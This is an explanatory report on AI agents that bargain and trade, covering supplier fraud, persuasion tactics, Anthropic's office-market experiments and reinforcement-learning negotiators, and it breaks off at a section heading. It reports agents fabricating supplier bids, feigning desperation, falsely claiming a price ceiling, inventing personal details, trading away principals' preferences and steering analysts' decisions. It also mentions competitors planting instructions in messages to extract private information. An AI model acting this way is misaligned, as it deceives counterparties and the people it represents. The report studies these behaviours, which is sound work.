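An agent must trust some suppliers to have anything to sell, but it will overpay or lose its deposits if it trusts them all. Suppose an established supplier charges the shop $15 an item and always delivers, while a new one asks for $12 an item in advance. If the new supplier delivers 70% of the time and keeps the money otherwise, each item that arrives costs the shop an average of $12 / 0.7 = $17.14. The new supplier is cheaper only if it delivers more than 80% of orders. A small first order is a sensible test because it limits the loss if the supplier is a fraud and keeps a cheaper source available if it isn't.

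At the end of July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the ranking with an average final balance of $11,181.87 over five runs, according to TechFeed. That is about 18% of the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could make, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited by Epoch AI. The $63,000 is an estimate of potential earnings, not a person's actual result. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes the same record to a competitive simulation, but TechFeed lists a separate balance of about $7,000 for Opus 5 in Vending-Bench Arena, where agents compete.

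An agent's final balance is a poor measure of how well it judges suppliers, because the balance also depends on pricing, stock and record-keeping. An agent could fall for several frauds and make up the loss with good prices. A more direct clue comes from a post collected by Backlist, which cites Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 4.8. The model did worse on Vending-Bench than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, partly because it was weak at resisting adversarial agents. Like the haggling results in the previous section, this suggests that a newer model isn't always harder to cheat.

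The deception went both ways. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while setting its record, presumably to get better prices. For a supplier's agent, "another firm has quoted me $12" is therefore another claim that the buyer could easily have made up, even when the buyer is a reputable company's model.

### Pleas, insults and charm

A counterparty can also sway an agent by being persistent, pitiful or pleasant. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* (2026) studies this weakness in auctions, markets and games in which players contribute to a shared pot, where a model's choices can be compared with an exact equilibrium. It also tests the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much and were susceptible to both anchoring and strategic pressure.

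Departing from an equilibrium is sometimes harmless. A rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock does fine against opponents who choose at random, and does worse only when an opponent notices the habit. Most of a shop's human customers will never learn its agent's habits, but a purchasing program can, so exploitability matters more as programs make up more of the customers.

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known early demonstration, in which agents pretended to be desperate. The paper introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which language models divide money, trade resources and haggle over prices. In the haggling game, the item cost the seller 40 units of an invented currency and was worth 60 to the buyer. Some agents were told to act desperate. One GPT-4 buyer wrote that its funds were very limited and begged for a price of 45,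 but in its private reasoning it described the desperation as a way to get a better deal. Pretending to be desperate raised an agent's payoff by 20% when it negotiated against standard GPT-4.

Insults also worked. When one agent offered its opponent half of $100, the opponent mocked the offer as unimpressive and got $60. These models are several generations old, so the 20% figure is of historical interest. Researchers have since tested trained agents against sellers that beg or insult.

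A plea of poverty can be informative, because a customer with little money really does have a lower limit. Suppose the shop's agent asks $18 for an item that cost the shop $15, and the customer replies, "I only have $16." If the agent gives in, the shop earns $1. If it holds firm, the shop earns $3 from a customer who was pretending and nothing from one who was telling the truth. Giving in is therefore better only if more than two-thirds of such pleas are true. Either mistake costs the shop little here, because $16 is still above cost. Giving in is much more expensive for an agent with no price floor, as when Claudius gave away a tungsten cube.

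A counterparty's manner can also affect whether there is a deal at all. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Advancing AI Negotiations* by holding a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other agent in three settings: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The first analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations. The published version covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

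Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on self-interest. Warm agents reached more deals in all the settings. In the rental and job negotiations, which covered several terms, they also earned more points overall. But when agents did reach a deal, warm ones got less from it and dominant ones got more. Walsh reports that aggressive agents were more likely to fail to reach a deal. In the first analysis, however, dominance itself had no clear effect on the chance of agreement, so coldness may be the bigger problem.

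Comparing agents by profit per sale can favor the one that earns less in total, because it ignores lost sales. For example, out of ten possible sales, a friendly agent that closes nine at a profit of $1.50 each earns the shop $13.50, while a tougher one that closes five at $2.50 each earns $12.50.

The competition is weaker evidence that warmth *causes* good results. The participants chose their own instructions, and those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The choice of model matters too. GPT-4o-mini was unusually quick to walk away in TERMS-Bench. Charm that keeps counterparties talking is especially valuable if most of them are inclined to walk away, but it might be worth less against models that close nearly every deal anyway.

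The agent with the best overall results combined a pleasant manner with careful preparation. Its instructions required it to write private notes on its goals, its acceptable prices and the other side's likely priorities before it made an offer, and to keep them from the counterparty. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of agents. Its counterparties rated it above 97% of agents. Some competitors planted instructions in their messages to make other agents reveal private information, which could be very profitable but left a terrible impression on the other side.

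In a newer trial with real goods, Anthropic employees had Claude agents trade books for them in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. Agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their principals had ranked lower, so that everyone would get something. That was considerate, but it was at the expense of their principals, who may not have agreed to it.

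### The cost of suspicion

An agent that believed nothing would avoid most of these tricks, but it would also reject surprising claims that are true. For example, a customer might offer $10 and say the manager approved half price. Accepting gains the shop $10 if the claim is true and the stock is otherwise worthless, and loses $5 if the claim is false. Accepting is therefore profitable on average whenever the claim has more than a one-in-three chance of being true. An agent that demands near certainty will turn away many customers it should have believed.

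The experiments in this section hardly measure that loss. In NegotiationArena, every desperate agent was pretending. In the haggling over rice and soap, most claims about limits were misleading, and an agent that ignored all of them would have lost nothing. Such tests can detect a credulous agent, but they reward one that dismisses every claim, even true ones. A better test would mix true and false versions of the same unusual claim and count both the frauds an agent accepted and the honest customers it refused. Vending-Bench 2 comes closest, since an agent needs suppliers to make any money, but it combines both errors, and everything else, into one balance.

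Checking a claim is often better than guessing. Suppose asking the manager about the discount costs the shop $0.50 of the manager's time, and the answer is always right. The table shows the average result of each policy.

| Chance that the claim is true | Believe it | Refuse it | Check it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$4.70 | $0 | −$0.30 |
| 20% | −$2.00 | $0 | +$1.50 |
| 50% | +$2.50 | $0 | +$4.50 |
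| 95% | +$9.25 | $0 | +$9.00 |

Checking is best whenever the chance is between 5% and 90%. Within that range, the agent only needs to recognise that the claim matters and that somebody can verify it, without judging precisely how honest the customer is. The advantage shrinks if a check is slow or unreliable. An honest customer may leave if a manager takes two days to answer, and a customer who supplies the "manager's" phone number can have someone at that number confirm the claim.

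Anthropic seems to be looking for a similar balance. The 凤凰网 article cites a person familiar with the company's work as saying that it wants agents to be as doubtful as necessary without becoming excessively suspicious. The company is also considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation. Anthropic declined to comment.

Losses from believing false claims are visible, but gains missed by refusing true ones are not, so experience alone may make an agent too suspicious. A shop could correct for this by checking a random sample of the claims its agent has refused. If 8 out of 20 (40%) turned out to be true, the agent would have done better to believe them all.

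## Acting on incomplete instructions

An agent can value an offer and judge the customer correctly, yet still be unable to tell whether its principal wants the deal. The order from the first section, for forty items at $16.50 each on the day before a holiday, would earn the shop $60 but empty its shelves, and new stock can't arrive until after the holiday. If thirty holiday shoppers would pay the full $20, keeping the stock would earn $150, so the sale would leave the owner $90 worse off. But if the owner is about to close for the week, the sale is a $60 gain.

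The owner has said nothing about such orders, so the agent can infer what the owner would want, decline, or ask. If the shop is about to close, declining means missing out on $60. Accepting makes money on average only if the chance that the shop is about to close is above 60%. Asking is the obvious choice if the owner can answer before the customer leaves.

It is difficult to infer what an owner wants from a missing instruction, because owners leave things out for different reasons. The owner may never have thought about bulk orders, or may have thought it obvious that a shop keeps something to sell over a holiday, just as it is obvious that the shelves are not for sale.

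### A market run on short interviews

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how agents act on limited instructions when they trade people's real belongings. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic ran a second-hand market for employees in its San Francisco office, with Claude agents doing all the trading. The 69 volunteers each had $100 to spend. Afterwards, Anthropic paid them the $100 as a gift card, plus what their agents earned from sales and minus what the agents spent.

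Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's prompt. The agents then met on Slack, where a program picked them at random to advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language and couldn't consult the volunteers they represented, so when the interview hadn't covered something, an agent had to guess or let the offer go.

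In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Anthropic doesn't think real agents should work without any human involvement, as these did.

### A snowboard and nineteen ping-pong balls

One participant arrived to collect his goods and found that his agent had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. The purchase matched his taste very well, but a second snowboard is worth much less to most people than the first. Evidence that someone would like a thing also suggests they may already have it. The interviewer could have asked what he already owned, but nobody could ask him once trading began.

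Another participant, Mikaela, deliberately left her instructions incomplete. She told her agent that it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The snowboard agent had to guess what its principal wanted, but Mikaela had left the choice to her agent and capped the price, so any one item under $5 was within its instructions.

The buyer's agent explained why it wanted the balls by repeating a phrase from the seller's advertisement, "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility". Its principal had given it no preference, so it seems to have taken one from the seller. That did no harm at $3, but a seller who discovered which phrases work on agents could use them to sell more expensive goods. Anthropic raises a similar concern, that businesses may learn to compete for agents' attention as they already do for people's.

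Agents can also make up details that their instructions don't supply. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. During the long exchange that followed, an agent excused a slow reply by writing that life had been busy since it moved into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person trading online. The day with the dog still took place, so the invention harmed nobody. An agent that made up a delivery date for a café in the same way could commit the shop to a date it can't meet.

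### Stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and interviews, but only one run determined who got what. That run and one other used only Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

The table shows Anthropic's estimates of how much difference Opus made. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

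| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so a difference of about $2.50 is substantial. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. A laboratory-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Opus had asked for $60, and several interested buyers pushed the price up. Haiku, the weaker agent, had asked for $40, and a buyer talked it down. The asking prices, set before any haggling, account for $20 of the $30 difference.

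Participants got their models at random, so this is good evidence that the model mattered. The price estimates are slightly less reliable than the deal counts because they cover only items that sold, and which items sold was not random. Anthropic points out that the estimates would be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades. Its simple averages are less reliable still. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of having a weaker buyer, perhaps because the two groups traded different items.

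Upgrading every agent would not necessarily benefit everybody. Buyers pay more when sellers get higher prices, and if two agents want the same bike, only one can have it. The four runs produced 782 deals in total. The real run accounted for 186, and the other three averaged about 199, although two of them included the weaker model. This rough comparison gives no sign that a market of only Opus agents closes more deals. An additional deal is also not always a gain, since the 186 include the second snowboard.

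### What the agents didn't know about books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, also measured how well the agents understood their principals. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, so that Anthropic could check whether the agent would put any two of them in the same order as its principal.

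The agents' order matched on 61% of pairs, which Anthropic calls surprisingly good after such a short chat. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing.

A rough calculation shows what that is worth. Assume that a person's liking for different books and the agent's estimates of it both follow a bell curve. Matching on 61% of pairs then implies a correlation of

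sin(π/2 × (2 × 0.61 − 1)) ≈ 0.34

between the two. If the agent could simply take the book it ranked first, it would on average achieve 34% of the improvement that a perfect choice offers over a random one.

Trading makes the problem worse because two agents have to agree. In a hypothetical example, two people could swap books, and each has an agent that is right 61% of the time about which book its principal prefers. Both agents are honest and agree to swap whenever they think their principals would like it. The table shows how often they swap, and how often they would if longer interviews raised their accuracy to 80%.

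| What the two people want | Agents swap at 61% accuracy | Agents swap at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the other's book | 37% | 64% |
| Only one does | 24% | 16% |
| Neither does | 15% | 4% |

At 61% accuracy, the agents miss 63% of the swaps that both people would want, and they make some swaps that leave one or both people worse off. Better negotiating wouldn't fix either error, because the agents are already bargaining correctly on the information they have. The real losses are probably smaller than these figures suggest, because agents are more likely to misjudge two books that their principal likes about equally, and an agent that misses one swap can look for another.

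Anthropic found the same pattern in the actual market. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants. This limits what the bargaining results in the earlier sections show, because researchers told those models exactly what every chip, car or contract was worth. Those tests show whether a model can pursue a known goal, but a shop owner who delegates in a few sentences also needs the agent to work out what the goal is.

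Asking the principal more questions would help, but answering them takes time. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, describes users as trading decision quality against saved effort, and predicts that agents will make it easier to find out what people want. A five-minute chat may be enough for a free book. Few people would answer questions for an hour to get a slightly better book, but a shop owner about to hand over their entire stock might.

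### Instructions to bargain hard

Participants in Project Deal could also say how they wanted their agents to bargain. One, who was trading with colleagues, wanted people to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". Another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with those of the others.

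Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on price. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than others, which could also be chance. The agents did follow instructions about style. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent played the part, wiping away tears while it haggled over a bike.

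These results can't rule out a small benefit from bargaining hard. The participants chose their own instructions, so the aggressive ones may have differed in other ways, as their asking prices show. In Project Swap, Anthropic instead changed the models and instructions itself and re-ran every trading floor dozens of times. The model again affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did, but agents told to be tough did slightly better, according to the *Financial Times* report described in the previous section. The two projects don't really conflict, because an advantage too small to show up in a week of office trading might well appear over dozens of repetitions.

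Instructions mattered much more in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, but every competitor there used the same model, so the instructions were the main thing that could differ. The instructions were also complete strategies, whereas an agent told only to be tough has to work out how. Anthropic acknowledges another apparent conflict, with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected their agents' results. Telling an agent about the holiday stock probably helps a shop owner more than telling it what tone to take.

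### Losses that principals don't notice

In Project Deal, participants represented by the weaker model, Haiku, got worse prices but didn't rate their deals as less fair. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being fair, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants gave these ratings after Anthropic had shown them the results of all four runs, but not which model had represented them. In an ordinary market, they would have seen only one result and had even less to compare it with.

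The evidence that nobody noticed is weaker than the evidence that the prices differed. If the ends of the fairness scale stood for buyer and seller, Haiku's errors could cancel out in the average rating, since it paid too much when buying and charged too little when selling. Anthropic also asked people to rank the four bundles of items their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. That difference could be due to chance, but in a group this small, at least 20 people would have had to prefer the Opus run for the result to be statistically significant by the usual test. If about six in ten people really prefer the stronger agent's results, a survey of this size would fail to detect it about five times in six.

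People could also have had good reasons to rank a Haiku run first. Someone who overpaid by $3 for a lamp they wanted may be happier than someone who got a bargain on a lamp they didn't need.

If customers can't tell when an agent serves them badly, competition between agent suppliers won't correct the problem. People normally leave a bad estate agent because they can see that the house sold cheaply. A person whose agent loses $2.50 on each of 100 deals a year loses $250 a year, but no single deal looks wrong, so they have no reason to switch or pay for a better agent. The supplier then has little reason to improve the agent. People who can afford the stronger model would keep gaining at the expense of those who can't. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists greater inequality among the main risks of markets in which AI agents trade, and suggests auctions designed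 to allocate resources fairly.

Anthropic could see the difference because it sold the same goods several times with different agents. Someone selling their own bike can't make that comparison because they sell it only once. A marketplace or an independent tester could compare agents in simulated sales and publish the results, as consumer organisations do with washing machines.

Consulting the principal may not expose a poor agent either, because the agent can influence the answer. In another Anthropic experiment, 50 professional data analysts used Claude to advise a fictional farming cooperative, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian news report. The analysts made four choices between two reasonable methods, and a secret coin toss determined which one the agent would argue for. They chose the agent's option 86%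 of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. In explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent as their source. Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and the analysts were choosing statistical methods rather than bargaining. But if a shop agent asks "Shall I take this excellent offer for the whole stock?", the owner could also repeat the agent's opinion as their own.

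### Colleagues with $100 to spend

All the participants in both projects worked for Anthropic. This doesn't undermine the comparison of Opus with Haiku within Project Deal, since both models represented the same kind of people. But the 46% who would pay for an agent may not reflect the public, because people who build Claude and volunteer to let it sell their belongings are probably more enthusiastic about the idea. They may also write better instructions than ordinary users, whose agents could therefore have even less information.

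Anthropic also didn't try to make the market competitive or adversarial, and the sellers were colleagues who would see their buyers again. Many of the goods were things people wanted to get rid of, and much of the spending came out of a $100 gift. Few deals could therefore leave anyone much worse off, so Project Deal provides little evidence of how often incomplete instructions lead agents to accept harmful deals. The small sums could also explain why people didn't notice worse prices. Someone who lost $2,500 on a car would have more reason to check what similar cars had sold for.

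It is also not safe to assume that the results from an office would hold across an economy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) cites Project Deal as a beginning and says that it remains very uncertain how agents will interact in large numbers.

Companies with more at stake also give fuller instructions. *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*, in The Business Times, reports that Bank of New York Mellon and Microsoft had their agents negotiate a trade in US government bonds. Microsoft's treasury department described the limits of an acceptable trade in advance. The bank's software controlled what the agents could do and with whom, and let both sides confirm that they understood the terms the same way. People then approved the result. The companies call it the first trade of its kind, and one success is little evidence of reliability.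 But Microsoft's agent had much less to guess than the one that bought the snowboard, and somebody could still have stopped the purchase.

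## Training agents to bargain with new opponents

Microsoft could tell its agent which bond trades were acceptable, but an agent also needs skill to get a good price within such limits. Developers can try to add that skill with reinforcement learning. The agent negotiates thousands of times in a simulation, and the training program makes the messages that earned high rewards more likely. The developer chooses the reward, the simulated opponent and the range of goods and prices, so the agent may become very good at one kind of bargaining but do badly with customers who bargain differently.

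### Books, hats and balls

This problem appeared in one of the first agents that learned to bargain in free text. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) used a game in which two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 conversations between people and trained a small network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

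They then had the network practise against a copy of itself, with its points as the reward. When both copies learned at once, their language drifted away from English. *Deal or no deal?*, Facebook's own account of the work, says the agents developed their own language for negotiating. This probably happened because the reward depended only on points, so two copies could do well with any code they shared. The researchers stopped the drift by freezing one copy and regularly retraining the other on the human conversations, but the learning agent then had only one, unchanging opponent to practise against.

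Some agents also planned ahead. Before each turn, they drafted ten possible messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the best average result. The table shows each agent's average points, with failed negotiations counted as zero, and how often it reached a deal.

| Agent | Points against the frozen copy | Deals | Points against people | Deals |
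|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Against people, the agent with both improvements scored no better than the one that only imitated. It averaged 8.0 points when it got a deal, but 43% of its negotiations failed. Since no item had a negative value, every failure was a missed gain. The agent tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on the frozen copy, but people often chose zero points over giving in. It also annoyed them by opening messages with "I agree" and then making a counteroffer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it learned this from the human conversations, where those words usually came near the end.

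A simulated partner can't reveal this weakness unless it walks away, as irritated people often do. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) used the same conversations and still measured rewards against a simulator that imitated people.

### A reward that a program can calculate

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B, an Alibaba language model with 30 billion parameters, to buy products. The seller was an unchanged copy of the same model. They haggled over 802 products from Amazon, for up to six rounds each. Both knew the list price, but only the buyer knew its budget and only the seller knew its cost. Each message contained private reasoning, a short remark to the other side and a formal move, such as an offer of $25. Software blocked any sale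 below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's mistakes.

For a purchase at price P, with budget B and seller's cost C, the formula is

reward = (B − P) / |B − C|

The program limits the score to between −1 and 1. A negotiation that ends without a deal scores 0. An offer above the budget, or a message in the wrong format, ends the negotiation with a score of −1. The reward is "verifiable" because a program can calculate it without anyone judging the conversation.

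One of the products was a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, which left $32.76 to divide. Before training, the buyer offered $50, received a counteroffer of $60, and then revealed its $56 budget. The seller accepted, so the reward was 0. After training, the buyer opened at $10, moved to $25, and then offered $30 with the false claim that it could "go no higher". The seller accepted. The price was $26 under the buyer's budget, so the reward was $26 / $32.76 ≈ 0.79.

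If the budget is below the seller's cost, the buyer should walk away. Suppose the budget is $14 and the cost is $15. Any sale must be at $15 or more, so the formula gives −1 or less, which the program records as −1. The buyer learns to avoid such deals, but the penalty is the same whether it overspends by $1 or $1,000. The reward is also the same for saving half of a possible $2 as for saving half of a possible $2,000. The buyer's principal would presumably want it to take more care with the larger sum.

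Each round of training used 64 products, and the buyer negotiated eight times over each. The training program compared the eight results and made the buyer's choices in the better negotiations more likely. Over 60 rounds, or about 30,700 negotiations, the buyer's behaviour went through four stages.

At first, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers. From round 12 to round 20, its offers were too low, and the seller kept refusing them. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and deals became more frequent again. After round 30, its opening offers fell again, but it still closed about 90% of the possible deals.

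Liu and colleagues credit the last stage to increasingly sophisticated persuasion, but the evidence for that is weak. The buyer may have just learned which sequence of prices this seller would accept. In the cologne example, the seller responded to the $10 offer by saying it couldn't go below $30, which was less than half the list price. By then, the buyer's only argument had been its tight budget. The main text also cites longer conversations as a sign of persuasion, but the appendix reports that conversations in which a deal was possible stabilized at a shorter length. Replaying the same offers with bland wording would show how much the wording contributed.

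### New products and hostile sellers

The researchers tested the buyer on 128 other products from the same collection. They also tested it against a new seller, GPT-5.4, and against the original seller with instructions to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4 in its high-reasoning setting.

| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | GPT-5.4's reward | Trained buyer's deals | GPT-5.4's deals |
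|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.766 | 0.402 | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 0.182 | 75.0% | 91.4% |
| Begging | 0.695 | 0.380 | 76.6% | 89.3% |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 | 73.2% | 63.7% |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 | 40.0% | 6.6% |

The trained buyer earned more in every row. It missed about a quarter of the possible deals with the begging seller and the GPT-5.4 seller, far more than GPT-5.4 did as a buyer, but its better prices more than made up for the missed deals.

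Some of the published figures conflict. The appendix gives GPT-5.4 higher rewards against the insulting seller (0.227) and the unyielding one (0.026). The trained buyer's results against the begging seller are also inconsistent. The paper reports that the buyer captured 69.9% of the surplus on the deals it closed. If it reached a deal in 76.6% of negotiations and failures scored zero, its average reward should be about 0.54, not 0.695. The same calculation gives GPT-5.4 about 0.37, so the trained buyer would still lead, but by less.

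Anthropic blamed much of Claudius's leniency on training for helpfulness, and these results suggest that training for profit can counteract such a tendency. In these tests, though, the buyer was always right to ignore pleas, because the researchers changed the seller's manner but not its costs. A real supplier's plea may be true. The tests also did not measure how exploitable the buyer is, because none of the sellers could learn over many negotiations how often the buyer's "best offer" was false.

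The new products may not have been a demanding test, because they came from the same collection as the training products. Opening at one-seventh of the list price is a good tactic when the seller's cost is a third of that price, as with the cologne. The invented shop pays $15 for an item it lists at $20, so a buyer using the same tactic would open at about $3 and might waste most of its six rounds on offers the shop could never accept.

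### Learning from people's preferences

A buyer may care about more than the price. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, asked people to compare pairs of negotiations and used their choices to build a score called MERIT:

MERIT = 1.01 × savings + 0.88 × movement + 1.10 × match

*Savings* is the buyer's share of the surplus. *Movement* is how far the price fell from the seller's first ask, as a fraction of the gap between that ask and the seller's cost. *Match* is how closely the product resembles what the buyer wanted.

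Suppose a buyer with a $500 budget wants a camera that cost the seller $400. The seller asks $550 and they agree on $450. Savings is 50/100 = 0.5, movement is 100/150 ≈ 0.67, and match is 1, so the score is about 2.2 out of 3.

MERIT is risky as the only goal because failed negotiations score zero. A buyer that paid $510 for the same camera would exceed its budget but still score more than 1.2, because it got the right product and some discount. Accepting a harmful deal therefore scores higher than making no deal. Oh and colleagues rely on a separate instruction in the prompt to keep the buyer within its budget.

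They used the score in two ways. The first was to put the formula in the buyer's prompt and tell it to estimate the seller's cost as it bargained, with no further training. In single-product negotiations against a DeepSeek seller, this raised GPT-5.1's average saving from $22.50 to $30.70 per attempt. Much of the benefit may come from thinking about the seller's position. In a separate test with older models, a prompt that asked the buyer to consider the seller's likely cost and flexibility did about as well as one with the formula.

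The MERIT prompt did not always save the most money. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the buyer, it saved $19.60 per attempt. A fixed schedule that raised the offer steadily from 50% to 100% of the budget saved $40.60, even though it closed only 67% of the deals.

The other method did change the model, by training gpt-oss-20b to imitate negotiations that people had preferred. The examples came from one type of market, in which the buyer could choose among several products and either side could lie. The researchers then tested the model in nine types of market, against a seller that did not appear in the training examples.

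| Test | MERIT before | MERIT after | Deals before | Deals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product | 1.325 | 1.332 | 89.3% | 89.6% |
| Several products | 0.986 | 1.459 | 65.3% | 93.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came in markets with several products, like those in the examples. In those markets, the average score per completed deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57, so the model had mostly learned to close more deals. Closing more deals reduces missed gains, but it doesn't show that the model became better at judging unfamiliar offers.

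### Terms with no place in the reward

Price was the only term in Liu and colleagues' simulation, but a developer might allow other terms and keep the same reward. A seller could then offer the trained Qwen buyer the cologne for $28 instead of $30 if it gives up the right to return it. Accepting would raise the reward from 0.79 to 0.85, whatever the right of return was worth to the principal. Training would therefore teach the buyer to give up such terms for small discounts, whereas a fixed rule that leaves out a term only ignores it.

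Oh and colleagues include markets where the buyer can pay in instalments, so their agents discuss how to pay as well as the price and the product. However, MERIT has no term for the timing of payments, so a camera scores the same at $450 today as at $450 spread over a year, although most buyers would prefer to spread the payments.

A program calculates the match score from the similarity of the words, so it can score even a product that nobody has listed. But word similarity is a poor measure of value. The program rated a drawstring bag as slightly closer to a leather bag than a backpack was. It could also score a restaurant voucher, but with no information about whether the principal ever eats there.

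A useful test would leave one kind of term out of training. For example, the developer could train an agent on price and delivery, then tell it how much its principal values a warranty and see whether it trades the warranty sensibly. Neither study ran such a test, so neither shows that training helps with the café's year-long order or with barter.

### People offer machines less

Even human conversations may be misleading training data, because people can behave differently when they know they are bargaining with a machine. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 participants in Osaka divided 100 points in a laboratory game, some with another person and some with GPT-5.4. If the second player refused the opening offer, they made a counteroffer, and the first player could then make one final offer. Each delay reduced the value of a point to 60% for the first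 player and 40% for the second.

If both players cared only about their own points, the first would offer 16. In the last stage, the first player could claim everything, so the second would have to offer 60 in the stage before and keep 40. Those 40 points are worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 at the start.

Participants were much more generous than that, but they offered less to the AI (38.2 points on average) than to people (41.7). They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 games with another person and in 9 of 130 with the AI. The most common offers to people were in the forties, while those to the AI were in the thirties.

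An agent that had learned from human games to hold out for 40 would therefore refuse many of the offers it received. Refusing puts the second player at a large disadvantage, because it would need 95 points in the next stage to match an offer of 38 now.

Customers might be more generous to a shop's agent because it earns money for its owner. Fu and colleagues tested a version in which the AI's points could go to another participant, but the average offer was still only 38.3. People became more willing to accept less than half from the AI, and 97.6% of such opening offers succeeded, up from 86.0%. The participants were mostly students exchanging numbers in a simple game, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a shop.

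In their 2017 tests, Lewis and colleagues told participants that their partners were human, so the results don't show how people would treat a partner they knew was an AI agent.

### General skill or fit to the simulator

The best evidence of general skill is the trained Qwen buyer's performance against the GPT-5.4 seller. Its reward dropped 47% from the familiar seller to this new one, but GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer dropped 55%, so the trained buyer still earned more.

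However, nearly half of the improvement against the GPT-5.4 seller came from staying within budget, which a price check in code could have enforced without any training. The untrained model earned −0.274 against this seller, and training raised its reward by 0.68. The untrained model exceeded its budget in 32.4% of those negotiations, losing a full point each time, while the trained buyer never did. Against the familiar seller, staying within budget explains only about 0.10 of an improvement of 0.75.

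The rest looks mostly like real skill at haggling over prices with language models, which may not work on people. In 2017, reinforcement learning raised an agent's average score against the simulated partner by 1.7 points but lowered it against people by 0.4. Modern models write far better, but Liu and colleagues' buyer also practised against a single unchanging opponent and never bargained with a person.

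## Combining limits, procedures and referral to a person

Any shop can restrict what its agent decides, even though few can retrain a language model. The owner can set limits, make the agent look things up before it quotes a price, or have it pass some offers to a person. Each restriction prevents some harmful acceptances but also loses some good deals, so the owner has to decide how much to restrict the agent.

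### How much freedom to give an agent

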